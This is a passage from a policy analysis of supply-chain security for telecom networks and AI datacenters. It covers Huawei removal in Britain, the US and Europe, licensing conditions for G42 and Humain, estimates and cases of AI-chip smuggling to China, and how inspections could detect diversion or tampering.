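American sanctions had already delayed the engineers' purchases of testing tools. When the US government put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, it also listed the British subsidiary that the centre belonged to. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company to avoid the restrictions.

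Huawei said the decision was "about US trade policy and not security". An American trade rule did trigger it, but the NCSC's reasoning also makes sense on security grounds. The centre's knowledge applied to specific products built with specific parts, and much of it lost its value once the parts changed. A datacenter inspector faces the same problem on a smaller scale whenever a server builder changes a supplier between production batches.

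The ban became legally binding in October 2022, when ministers sent a direction to 35 operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued directive on Huawei exclusion from 5G networks in UK* lists the interim deadlines. Operators had to remove Huawei from sites significant to national security by 28 January 2023, cut its share of full-fibre broadband networks to 35 per cent by 31 October 2023, and remove it from the core of their networks by the end of 2023. The core is the central equipment that routes calls and data. The minister, Donelan, explained in *2022 Statement of the 5G Network Removal of Huawei Equipment* (2022) that she had postponed the core deadline from January 2023 because a few operators might otherwise have had to cut off millions of customers.

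BT, the former state monopoly, missed the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from its core network. By the start of 2024 it had moved all its 4G and 5G traffic off that equipment, but not its 2G and 3G services, which BT told Mobile World Live carried less than 1 per cent of its traffic. The law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of revenue, or £100,000 a day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *BT Falls Short of Huawei Rip-Out Deadline With 99% Data Moved*. BT's main competitors had much less to do. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Vodafone had no Huawei equipment in its core, and that Three and Virgin Media said they had met the deadline.

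BT reported its progress as a share of traffic, which is a reasonable measure of how much a hostile supplier could intercept but does not show how many Huawei devices remain. A device that carries no customer traffic may still be switched on and connected to the operator's management network, and an attacker could use it to reach everything else on that network.

### Paying for removal in the United States

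American law separates deciding which suppliers are dangerous from removing their equipment. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, the FCC, the telecom regulator, keeps a "covered list" of equipment that national security agencies or Congress have judged an unacceptable risk. The FCC published the first list in March 2021, with equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It has since added other companies and no longer approves new models of covered equipment for sale.

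The big American carriers had mostly avoided Huawei, but small rural ones had bought its equipment because it was cheap. Congress therefore created a programme, usually called "rip and replace", to reimburse carriers with up to 10 million customers for removing, destroying and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment.

Congress voted $1.9 billion for it in December 2020. Carriers asked for about $5.6 billion, and in July 2022 the FCC approved 126 applications with reasonable costs of $4.98 billion, or nearly $40 million each on average. The shortfall was:

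$4.98 billion − $1.9 billion = $3.08 billion

The FCC could offer most recipients only about 40 cents for each approved dollar. Some carriers said they could not finish, and some warned they would have to shut down parts of their networks. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion against the proceeds of a future auction of radio frequencies. Each carrier had one year to finish after its first payment, but the FCC gave many carriers extensions, some into 2026.

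For four years, the United States officially regarded this equipment as a threat while much of it kept running, because nobody had paid to replace it. A condition that made a Gulf operator replace thousands of Chinese optical modules would have the same problem unless it specified who would pay. The operator of an AI datacenter could afford the replacement more easily than a rural phone company could. At $350,000 each, the accelerator servers in the 1,000-server hall described earlier would cost $350 million, and new modules would add a small percentage to that.

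### Europe's voluntary measures

The EU has no direct power over national security, which is the responsibility of its member states. In January 2020 the member states and the European Commission agreed on the 5G toolbox, a list of recommended measures that included restricting high-risk suppliers and keeping them out of sensitive parts of the network. Each government decided for itself whether to apply the measures.

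By June 2023 only ten of the 27 EU member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. The European Commission then said publicly that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. In July 2024 Germany, the largest market, agreed with its operators that they would remove Chinese components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. For the rest of the network, the operators promised to replace only the Chinese management software, by the end of 2029. They can therefore keep Huawei antennas and radio units on German masts indefinitely.

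In January 2026 the Commission proposed making such restrictions compulsory through a revised Cybersecurity Act. The EU could designate high-risk suppliers, and mobile operators would have 36 months from the publication of the list to remove those suppliers' key components. Huawei objected that the proposal would exclude companies based on country of origin rather than technical evidence. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can take effect.

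The proposal covers not just phone networks but all 18 sectors that EU cybersecurity law treats as critical. One of these is digital infrastructure, which includes datacenters, so an AI datacenter in Frankfurt or Milan could eventually face a European ban on certain suppliers as well as American conditions on its AI chips. If the European and American lists of banned companies differed, the operator would have to comply with both.

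### Who confirms that the equipment has gone

In Britain, the telecom regulator Ofcom monitors the removal of Huawei equipment. The UK government's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003* requires it to collect information from 35 operators and report to the minister after each deadline. The operators calculate their own percentages for the 35 per cent limits and supply lists of the sites and equipment behind them. Ofcom reports the figures "as calculated by the Relevant Providers", and the direction does not require it to visit any site. The operators include the British subsidiaries of China Telecom and China Mobile, so the scheme relies on two Chinese state-owned groups to declare how much Huawei equipment they use.

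For the core network, an intermediate step, the direction requires Ofcom to obtain a list of any Huawei equipment still in use. For the last and largest step, the complete removal of Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027, Ofcom need only obtain information about "the extent" of any remaining use. The report on that step is due on 31 March 2028.

The public cannot follow the results. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2024) shows that the report on core networks reached the minister on 27 March 2024, but Ofcom withheld even a summary because the law protects information about individual businesses. When asked in 2026 which of the four big mobile companies had broken the direction, Ofcom said that it held no such list and that the government department in charge would have it (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Almost two years after the centre's oversight board issued its 2021 report,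 the next one was still unpublished. The Telegraph attributed the decision not to publish it to the then culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

The American programme produces better evidence because the government is paying. A carrier has to itemise the equipment it wants to replace, report on its progress and spending, make the old machines unusable, keep records of their destruction, and certify at the end whether it has complied. The FCC can audit the carrier and inspect its sites, and a carrier that lied could have to repay the money. The inventories are also likely to be fairly complete, since carriers get nothing for equipment they leave out. Carriers have a reason to exaggerate, but an auditor can catch this by asking for purchase records.

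Neither system amounts to an independent search of the network, though such a search would not be very difficult. Inspectors could start with the operator's equipment register from before the ban and trace each serial number to a disposal record. They could then scan the management network for Huawei's registered address prefixes and check that the operator had ended its Huawei support contracts and software licences. Site visits could test the result. If 1 per cent of a large network's sites still had Huawei equipment, inspectors who visited 299 random sites would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A team visiting two sites a day would need about 150 days.

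### G42's promise to give up Huawei

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. The company builds datacenters and AI systems, and for years it worked with both American and Chinese suppliers, including Huawei.

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the US House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. He alleged that G42 had close links to Chinese companies that support China's military, and that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, was connected to some of them. G42 denied having ties to the Chinese government or its military industry. No court or regulator has publicly upheld Gallagher's claims.

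G42 had already begun to cut its ties with China. In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both Chinese and American partners and was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep the American ones. Two months later its investment fund said it had sold its holdings in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies backed the deal with the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding document that gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

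Smith told Reuters the following month that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. Microsoft was therefore both G42's investor and the enforcer of its security commitments. It has good reasons to enforce them, since its own software and AI models run on the equipment and a scandal would damage its standing in Washington. But it would also lose money by declaring its partner in breach. In July 2024 two Republican committee chairmen asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42 before the deal went further.

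The UAE had refused a broader version of the same bargain. In 2021 the United States wanted it to keep Huawei out of its 5G networks as part of a sale of F-35 fighter aircraft. The UAE suspended the talks that December, partly over the restrictions that came with the aircraft. Removing Huawei equipment from one company's datacenters is much cheaper than replacing a country's phone networks. But G42's promise covers only its own datacenters, so traffic between them and Emirati users may still cross Huawei equipment that belongs to a phone company.

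### The November 2025 approvals

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department said it had authorised exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and to Humain, an AI company that belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The GB300 is a version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Even at the 36,000 TPP of the older B200, each company's allowance would come to:

35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP

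That is 105 times the level at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence to serve Chinese customers. Commerce made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements and assigned BIS to oversee them.

G42 says it meets such requirements through its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls for running American technology in line with US export rules. The company has publicly described the environment's aims and the general areas it covers, such as security and compliance, but not whether the controls ban Chinese optical modules, who supplies the reference values for the firmware, or how often anyone counts the chips.

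| Point | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents for each company | Delivery dates and serial numbers |
| Chinese equipment | G42's promise to phase it out | An inventory, or an independent check of the removal |
| Security controls | The name and general purpose of G42's framework | The detailed requirements and test results |
| Monitoring | BIS is responsible; Microsoft can enforce its own agreement | How often BIS visits, and what it finds |
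| Penalties | BIS can withhold licences; Microsoft can go to arbitration | Whether either has ever threatened to |

The secrecy is partly justified, because a full list of security measures would help an attacker. But publishing a list of banned suppliers or the date of the last inspection would not help anyone break in. Britain published its engineers' criticisms of equipment that was still running in its networks, and the oversight board, including its Huawei members, agreed that the reports needed no confidential annex.

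Several events in 2026 changed the conditions for this monitoring by BIS. In January the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. In March, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon datacenters in the UAE and Bahrain. Smugglers might exploit such an attack, because an operator could report stolen accelerators as destroyed and inspectors might be unable to travel for weeks to check the count. A licence could deal with this by requiring the operator to keep the wreckage of any damaged server until someone has read its serial numbers.

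Under the rule of 19 November 2026, new purchases by G42 and Humain still depend on BIS, and both companies would need permission to rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. For G42, this makes part of its earlier promise to choose the American side a legal duty, but the duty covers its customers, not Huawei equipment.

### How an inspector's job differs in a datacenter

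| | Telecom network | AI datacenter |
|---|---|---|
| Location of equipment | Thousands of masts, cabinets and exchanges | One building or a few |
| What a dishonest operator would hide | Old equipment that it has not removed | Missing accelerators or forbidden customers |
| Software | Can differ between operators | Often one version on all machines of a type |
| Taking a device out of service | Cuts off customers | Delays or moves a computing job |
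| Remote proof of identity | Varies by device, and old equipment often has none | Recent accelerators can sign a reply |
| Who can punish the operator | A national regulator, with fines | BIS, mainly by withholding chips |

The layout of an AI datacenter makes the inspector's work much easier. Britain needed several years to deal with circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system, partly because technicians often had to visit them in person. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the boards by the end of 2019 and another 35 per cent by the end of 2020. Another 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter to do. The GB300s, by contrast, usually come in racks of 72, with four accelerators in each of 18 trays. An allowance of 35,000 would fill about 486 racks:

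35,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 486 racks

486 × 18 = 8,748 trays

Two inspectors working separately, at ten minutes a tray, could make the 299 random checks needed to detect a 1 per cent loss in about 25 hours each. The racks also make vendors simpler to verify, because the switches connecting the 72 accelerators are Nvidia's own.

The British experience is most useful as a model for checking software. In 2019 the British centre completed roughly one product evaluation per member of staff. If each software version took as much work as one of Huawei's products, checking the 60 new versions a year estimated earlier for one hall would take about 56 people. That is too many for a single hall, but many halls run the same Nvidia, AMI and Arista versions, so one laboratory could check them for all of those halls. The British centre could not do this for base stations, which differed from one operator to the next.

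A datacenter inspector has a harder task than a telecom inspector in one respect. The telecom inspector looks for equipment that should not be there, and a phone company that keeps an old Huawei switch does so because replacing it is expensive, so it has no reason to build a replica. The accelerators in a datacenter are worth more in China than their owner paid for them, which gives the owner a reason to sell them and leave replicas in their place. The inspector therefore has to establish that they are all present and working. Britain's removal of Huawei from 5G has an end date of 31 December 2027, but checks on accelerators have to continue because a chip can be removed after it passes inspection.

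Britain also has leverage that BIS lacks. It could get Huawei's source code because Huawei wanted to keep selling to British operators, and it can fine those operators because they are British businesses. Huawei gains nothing by helping a BIS inspector in Abu Dhabi, and BIS's main power over G42 and Humain is to refuse the next shipment. It would therefore be sensible to approve the 35,000 chips in stages and inspect each batch before releasing the next.

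## Whether the conditions reduce diversion and tampering

Smuggling leaves more evidence than tampering. Customs offices record shipments, Chinese brokers advertise for buyers, and prosecutors publish indictments. Researchers can therefore at least estimate how many restricted chips reach China, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how many servers have been altered.

### How many chips reach China

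According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had probably moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.3. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

The research institute estimated this range in two ways. Its analysts listed the diversions that prosecutors or journalists had alleged, discounted the doubtful ones, and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Separately, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each seems to handle, which gave 700,000.

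The agreement is reassuring, but each method relies on a guess. For the list, the guess is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the alleged cases really did reach China:

150,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000 if investigators detect 80 per cent

150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000 if they detect 25 per cent

150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,500,000 if they detect 10 per cent

Epoch AI used 25 per cent as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion, and considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, also account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on its list, or 89 per cent. No court has yet established how many chips either case involved.

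The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That would be about 1.2 million H100s, at 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, or about 840,000 B200s, at about 14 kilowatts per server. That many B200s would be equivalent to 1.9 million H100s.

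The firm's model is private, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) includes some of the evidence. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The same customs category covers ordinary servers, which are legal to export, but the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too high for ordinary machines.

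SemiAnalysis puts this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. That would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, which would draw roughly 0.4 gigawatts. The public trade data therefore supports about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. Evidence for the rest would have to come from earlier years, other routes and the firm's private sources.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
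| CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| The newsletter ChinaTalk, as cited by Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or perhaps 1.2 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents | None published |

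These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting sellers. Trade data provides a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would cover about 9,000 servers at $350,000 each.

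Shipments that outsiders can document individually are much smaller. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. Kondi wrote that this almost certainly understates the real volume.

Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible as a description of the world's stock of AI chips, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 3 per cent of it has been smuggled. But the controls are meant to limit China's computing power, and smuggled chips make up a third of that, which is a large share.

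### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). The company installed servers in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found only about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight datacenter operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

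Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

The law firm could quickly find out whether many chips are missing. If 50,000 of the 136,000 were gone, seven random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The serial numbers would have to come from Nvidia's sales records, because Megaspeed's own stock list might omit the missing chips, and each selected chip would have to sign a cryptographic challenge. Counting boxes in a warehouse would prove little, because they could hold dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case. BIS should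 choose the sample itself, because Megaspeed is paying for the census.

A ban by a chip's designer does little if server builders and distributors keep selling. US investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*). Eighteen months later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Nvidia says it cut the company off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that imports continued afterwards, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. At $350,000 a server, $787 million would buy about 2,250 servers.

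### Singapore, Malaysia, Shanghai and Taiwan

Singapore has charged an executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. With eight accelerators each, the servers would hold more than 7,300. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware it had imported. Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed itself over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

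On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers stopped 30 servers worth $12.2 million in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the shipping documents described them as electric components. The servers were moving from one Asian country to another without the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one involving 72 servers seized in June. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the documents for the June shipment described it as "computer components".

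Bloomberg found serial numbers in Chinese documents for a system with 72 Blackwell chips, installed in a Shanghai datacenter linked to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed. The Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte matched the numbers to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, and said it did not know how the machine got to China. Gigabyte relied on a written assurance from each customer as its safeguard, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Chinese central bank records also listed equipment at the site as loan collateral. Because the borrowers had to describe the machines accurately to their lenders, they created better provenance records than the export system did.

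Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have indicted nine people over an alleged scheme to illegally export Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary sold these servers only to approved buyers who signed a promise not to re-export them, and an order of eight or more triggered an on-site inspection. Flying Tiger Tech, a local trading firm, allegedly obtained approval and ordered 130 servers through a distributor, declaring that it would install them in Taiwan.

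Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, reports that 74 servers reached China and the authorities stopped 56. Those 56 were part of a batch of 64 sent through Japan, and were discovered because of problems with the documents.

### Which checks would have worked

The judgements in the table assume that the accused did what investigators suspect.

| Case | Did the chips reach the declared datacenter? | Inspection | Attestation with a chip register | Component tracing | Vendor exclusion |
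|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Many did; the rest are in dispute | Yes, if the sample came from Nvidia's records | Yes; missing chips would not reply | Partly, by comparing sales with installed stock | No |
| 917 servers, Singapore | Not established | Probably, at the declared address | Probably | Only afterwards | No |
| 30 servers, Malaysia | No; customs stopped them in transit | Not at a datacenter; a customs search did | Too late, since the servers were in boxes | Only to identify the seller | No |
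| Gigabyte server, Shanghai | Not established | Probably, soon after delivery | Yes, when it failed to report from Malaysia | Yes, and it did, about a year later | No |
| Nine people indicted in Taiwan | Apparently not | Yes; 130 servers need about two megawatts | Yes, within weeks of delivery | Only afterwards | No |

Vendor exclusion would have caught none of them, since all of the restricted chips were American.

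Inspection and attestation would probably have caught most of these cases, but only if someone had been required to check soon after delivery. In at least two cases, and perhaps four, the servers may never have entered the building named in the paperwork. An annual inspection of declared datacenters would miss such chips unless the inspector used the manufacturer's sales list to look for machines that had never arrived. The 60-day reporting deadline suggested earlier would address this.

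Customs officers stopped the Malaysian and Taiwanese shipments partly because of false descriptions or faulty paperwork. Any trading port can make such checks cheaply. For example, a shipment of "computer components" weighing several tonnes and insured for $12 million ought to attract attention.

These cases are a poor test of the datacenter conditions. Before 19 November 2026, exporters did not usually need a US licence to send accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Taiwan, so the buyers had mostly made promises to companies, not to BIS. It is mildly encouraging that none of the five cases involves a Gulf operator with a licence like those granted to G42 and Humain, but those licences are only about a year old and any inspection results are secret.

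Grunewald finds a common pattern in cases like these, in which a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has an obvious use for. In the Super Micro case, the buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm whose purchases would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's datacenters have a few hundred megawatts in total. A seller could have made that comparison at a desk before shipping anything.

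### Documented and disputed tampering

In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a leaked document from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It described how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants that would contact the agency, then repacked them and sent them on. Photographs showed staff opening a box marked Cisco. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and its security chief later said the company sometimes shipped equipment for sensitive customers to addresses with no connection to them.

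This is the best-documented case of tampering in transit, and it involved an American agency and American equipment. No one has shown that Cisco cooperated. A numbered seal might have exposed tampering by a careless team, and firmware measurements on arrival might have caught the implant if it changed firmware that the device measured. Banning Cisco would have helped only if the agency could not do the same to equipment from Cisco's competitors.

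The evidence for the most famous allegation about hardware is much weaker. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported, citing unnamed officials and company insiders, that Chinese military operatives had tiny chips added to Super Micro circuit boards at factories in China, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm hired by Super Micro examined sample boards and found nothing. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a follow-up in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced a board with an implanted chip.

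Even if the Bloomberg story were true, a headquarters test would have allowed the boards, because Super Micro is a Californian company.

By contrast, the recent intrusions into telecom carriers are well established. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group they link to China's government, had entered the networks of at least nine American carriers. The hackers collected call records and, for a smaller number of people, the content of calls and messages. China denies involvement. Cisco's security team reported in February 2025 that the intruders had used stolen login details in nearly all the cases the team investigated, and had probably exploited a 2018 Cisco flaw in one. Cisco had published a fix for that flaw the same year it was found.

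In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries listed other flaws the hackers had exploited in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, all American companies. A White House official said that a single administrator's account at one carrier had access to more than 100,000 routers.

| Case | Equipment | Reported route of entry | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA interceptions, disclosed in 2014 | Cisco and others | Implants added in transit | Leaked NSA document |
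| Australian carrier, 2012 | Huawei | Update containing malicious code | Unnamed former officials, reported by Bloomberg in 2021; Huawei denies it |
| African Union headquarters, 2012–17 | Datacenter supplied by Huawei and others | Nightly copying of data to Shanghai | Unnamed officials, reported by Le Monde in 2018; China and Huawei deny wrongdoing |
| Super Micro boards, 2018 report | Super Micro | Chip added in the factory | Unnamed sources; companies deny it |
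| BlackTech, disclosed in 2023 | Cisco routers | Administrator access, then altered firmware | Joint warning by US and Japanese agencies |
| Salt Typhoon, disclosed in 2024 | Cisco and other American makers | Stolen logins and known flaws | Joint warning by 13 countries |

Of these cases, only the one at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa is about a datacenter, but nobody has published logs or firmware that would let an outsider test the claim.

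### Does a vendor's nationality predict compromise?

The best-proven intrusions in this record involved American equipment, and the two cases involving Huawei rest on unnamed sources. British engineers found hundreds of ordinary flaws in Huawei's products but no sign that the Chinese state had planted them. This evidence does not establish that a maker's nationality is irrelevant.

But the record cannot show that. American carriers had mostly avoided Huawei, so hackers who broke into them would meet American equipment whatever their preferences. Suppose that Chinese makers supply 5 per cent of a country's network equipment, and that investigators study nine intrusions and find American equipment in all of them. If a Chinese device is exactly as likely to be the way in as an American one, the chance of that result is

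0.95⁹ ≈ 63 per cent

If Chinese devices are twice as likely to be the way in, they would account for 0.10 ÷ 1.05, or 9.5 per cent, of intrusions, and the chance of seeing none in nine is

0.905⁹ ≈ 41 per cent

Nine intrusions are too few to distinguish the two reliably. A proper test would compare the rate of compromise per device across makers whose devices have similar owners and maintenance, but no public dataset allows this.

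Public cases will underrepresent makers' cooperation with intelligence services, if it exists, because investigators are less likely to find it than hacking. A hacker who steals a password has to log in, move around and copy files, and each step may leave traces. A maker that helps an intelligence service can use its ordinary support connection or a signed update, which looks like normal business.

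The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and weakened many of its products, as journalists established in 2020. Its customers had chosen a supplier from a neutral country. The case is evidence that intelligence services work through manufacturers, and that the location of a company's official headquarters can be a very poor guide to which service is involved.

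Salt Typhoon showed that carriers that had kept Huawei out were still open to Chinese intelligence, because the hackers did not need the equipment maker's help. A datacenter that met every origin requirement but left an old flaw unpatched, or gave one account access to every switch, would also be vulnerable. Prompt patching, separate administrator accounts and two-step logins probably do more to reduce tampering than a list of banned makers, and an inspector can check all of them.

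### The case for excluding a vendor without proof

The strongest argument for exclusion applies even to a vendor that has done nothing wrong. An inspector who clears a switch today has examined only the software it runs today. The maker will send a new version within months, with a valid signature, and the operator will normally install it. A state that can give orders to the maker can therefore wait until it has a reason to act, such as a war over Taiwan, and then send a malicious update through a channel that passed every earlier inspection.

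China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei says that the law does not oblige it to install backdoors, that nobody has asked it to, and that it would refuse. But nobody outside China could verify a refusal, and even a vendor that is honest about its past may be unable to promise how it would respond to a future order.

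In July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A malicious update to the switches in an AI datacenter could stop a training run just as abruptly, or copy a model's weights, which would be harder to notice.

The operator could address part of this argument by testing each update and requiring a second signature before installing it, as suggested earlier for management controllers, and by denying the switches any connection to the internet. These measures would stop a crude attack but work less well against an update that behaves normally until a set date.

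The argument is strongest for devices that accept software from their maker and can reach many other machines, such as switches, storage systems and management controllers. It is much weaker for power supplies, cables and optical modules. Cameras are in between, but they are so cheap to replace that the question hardly matters.

Cost also favours excluding Chinese switches from a new hall. If the 625 switches in the 1,000-server hall cost $25,000 each, they would total about $15.6 million, or 4.5 per cent of the $350 million spent on servers. Most buyers of large Nvidia clusters already choose switches from Nvidia or another American company, so the exclusion often adds no cost. Excluding Chinese makers from this narrow group of devices is therefore reasonable even without proof of wrongdoing. The condition should describe the exclusion as a precaution against future orders, because there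 is not enough evidence to present it as a response to known tampering.

### Do smugglers find it worth the risk?

A check deters smugglers if it makes the business unprofitable. Epoch AI notes that chips may resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In the alleged Taiwanese scheme, 74 of 130 servers got through. If a server costs $350,000 and sells for 1.5 times as much, the smuggler gains $175,000 on each success and loses $350,000 on each seizure:

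74 × $175,000 − 56 × $350,000 = −$6.65 million

At twice the price, the gain on each success is $350,000:

74 × $350,000 − 56 × $350,000 = +$6.3 million

Even a seizure rate of 43 per cent may not deter a smuggler when prices are high, leaving aside freight, bribes and the risk of prison. Tighter controls also tend to raise prices. The US restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, and by July smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites. Stricter rules without better enforcement could make smuggling more profitable.

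Early signs suggest that the November 2026 rule has had an effect. *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that the new licence requirement has disrupted the South-East Asian route and that China is short of AI chips. The smugglers' move to Europe is evidence that they took the rule seriously, but it also means that a rule aimed at a few countries moves part of the problem elsewhere, at least until officials there begin checking. Europe is less convenient for smugglers because it is further from China, but it has many resellers and few officials who have ever looked for a diverted GPU.

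### Costs to operators

Honest operators have borne some of the burden. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries where shipments now need licences, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not ship servers already on order. Banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold, and operators that signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

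A rough calculation shows why delay matters so much. If the hall of 8,000 accelerators could rent each one for an assumed $2.50 an hour, its income would be

8,000 × $2.50 × 24 = $480,000 a day

Two inspections a year would cost the government about $50,000 at the staffing costs estimated earlier. Each day of waiting for a licence costs the operator nearly ten times that. A three-month wait would cost about $44 million in lost rent, though the operator would save some electricity and could use the time to finish the building.

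Checks that run in the background cost operators little, but approvals that hold up installation are expensive, and they cost honest operators as much as dishonest ones. BIS could greatly reduce the cost of these delays by hiring enough licensing staff and by letting operators start using new servers as soon as they pass attestation on arrival.

Chip sales by operators with Chinese tenants are a separate diversion risk. The chips will leave known buildings and pass through brokers, and many of the chips in the smuggling cases disappeared that way. BIS should ask each seller for the serial numbers and the buyer's name, and ask the buyer to have the chips report from their new site.

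### Would buyers turn to Chinese suppliers?

An operator that finds the American terms too onerous could buy Huawei's Ascend accelerators instead. In May 2025, days after the United States warned against Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using 3,000 of them, but withdrew the remarks a day later. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. The episode suggests that some governments are interested in the chips and that American pressure works on them for now.

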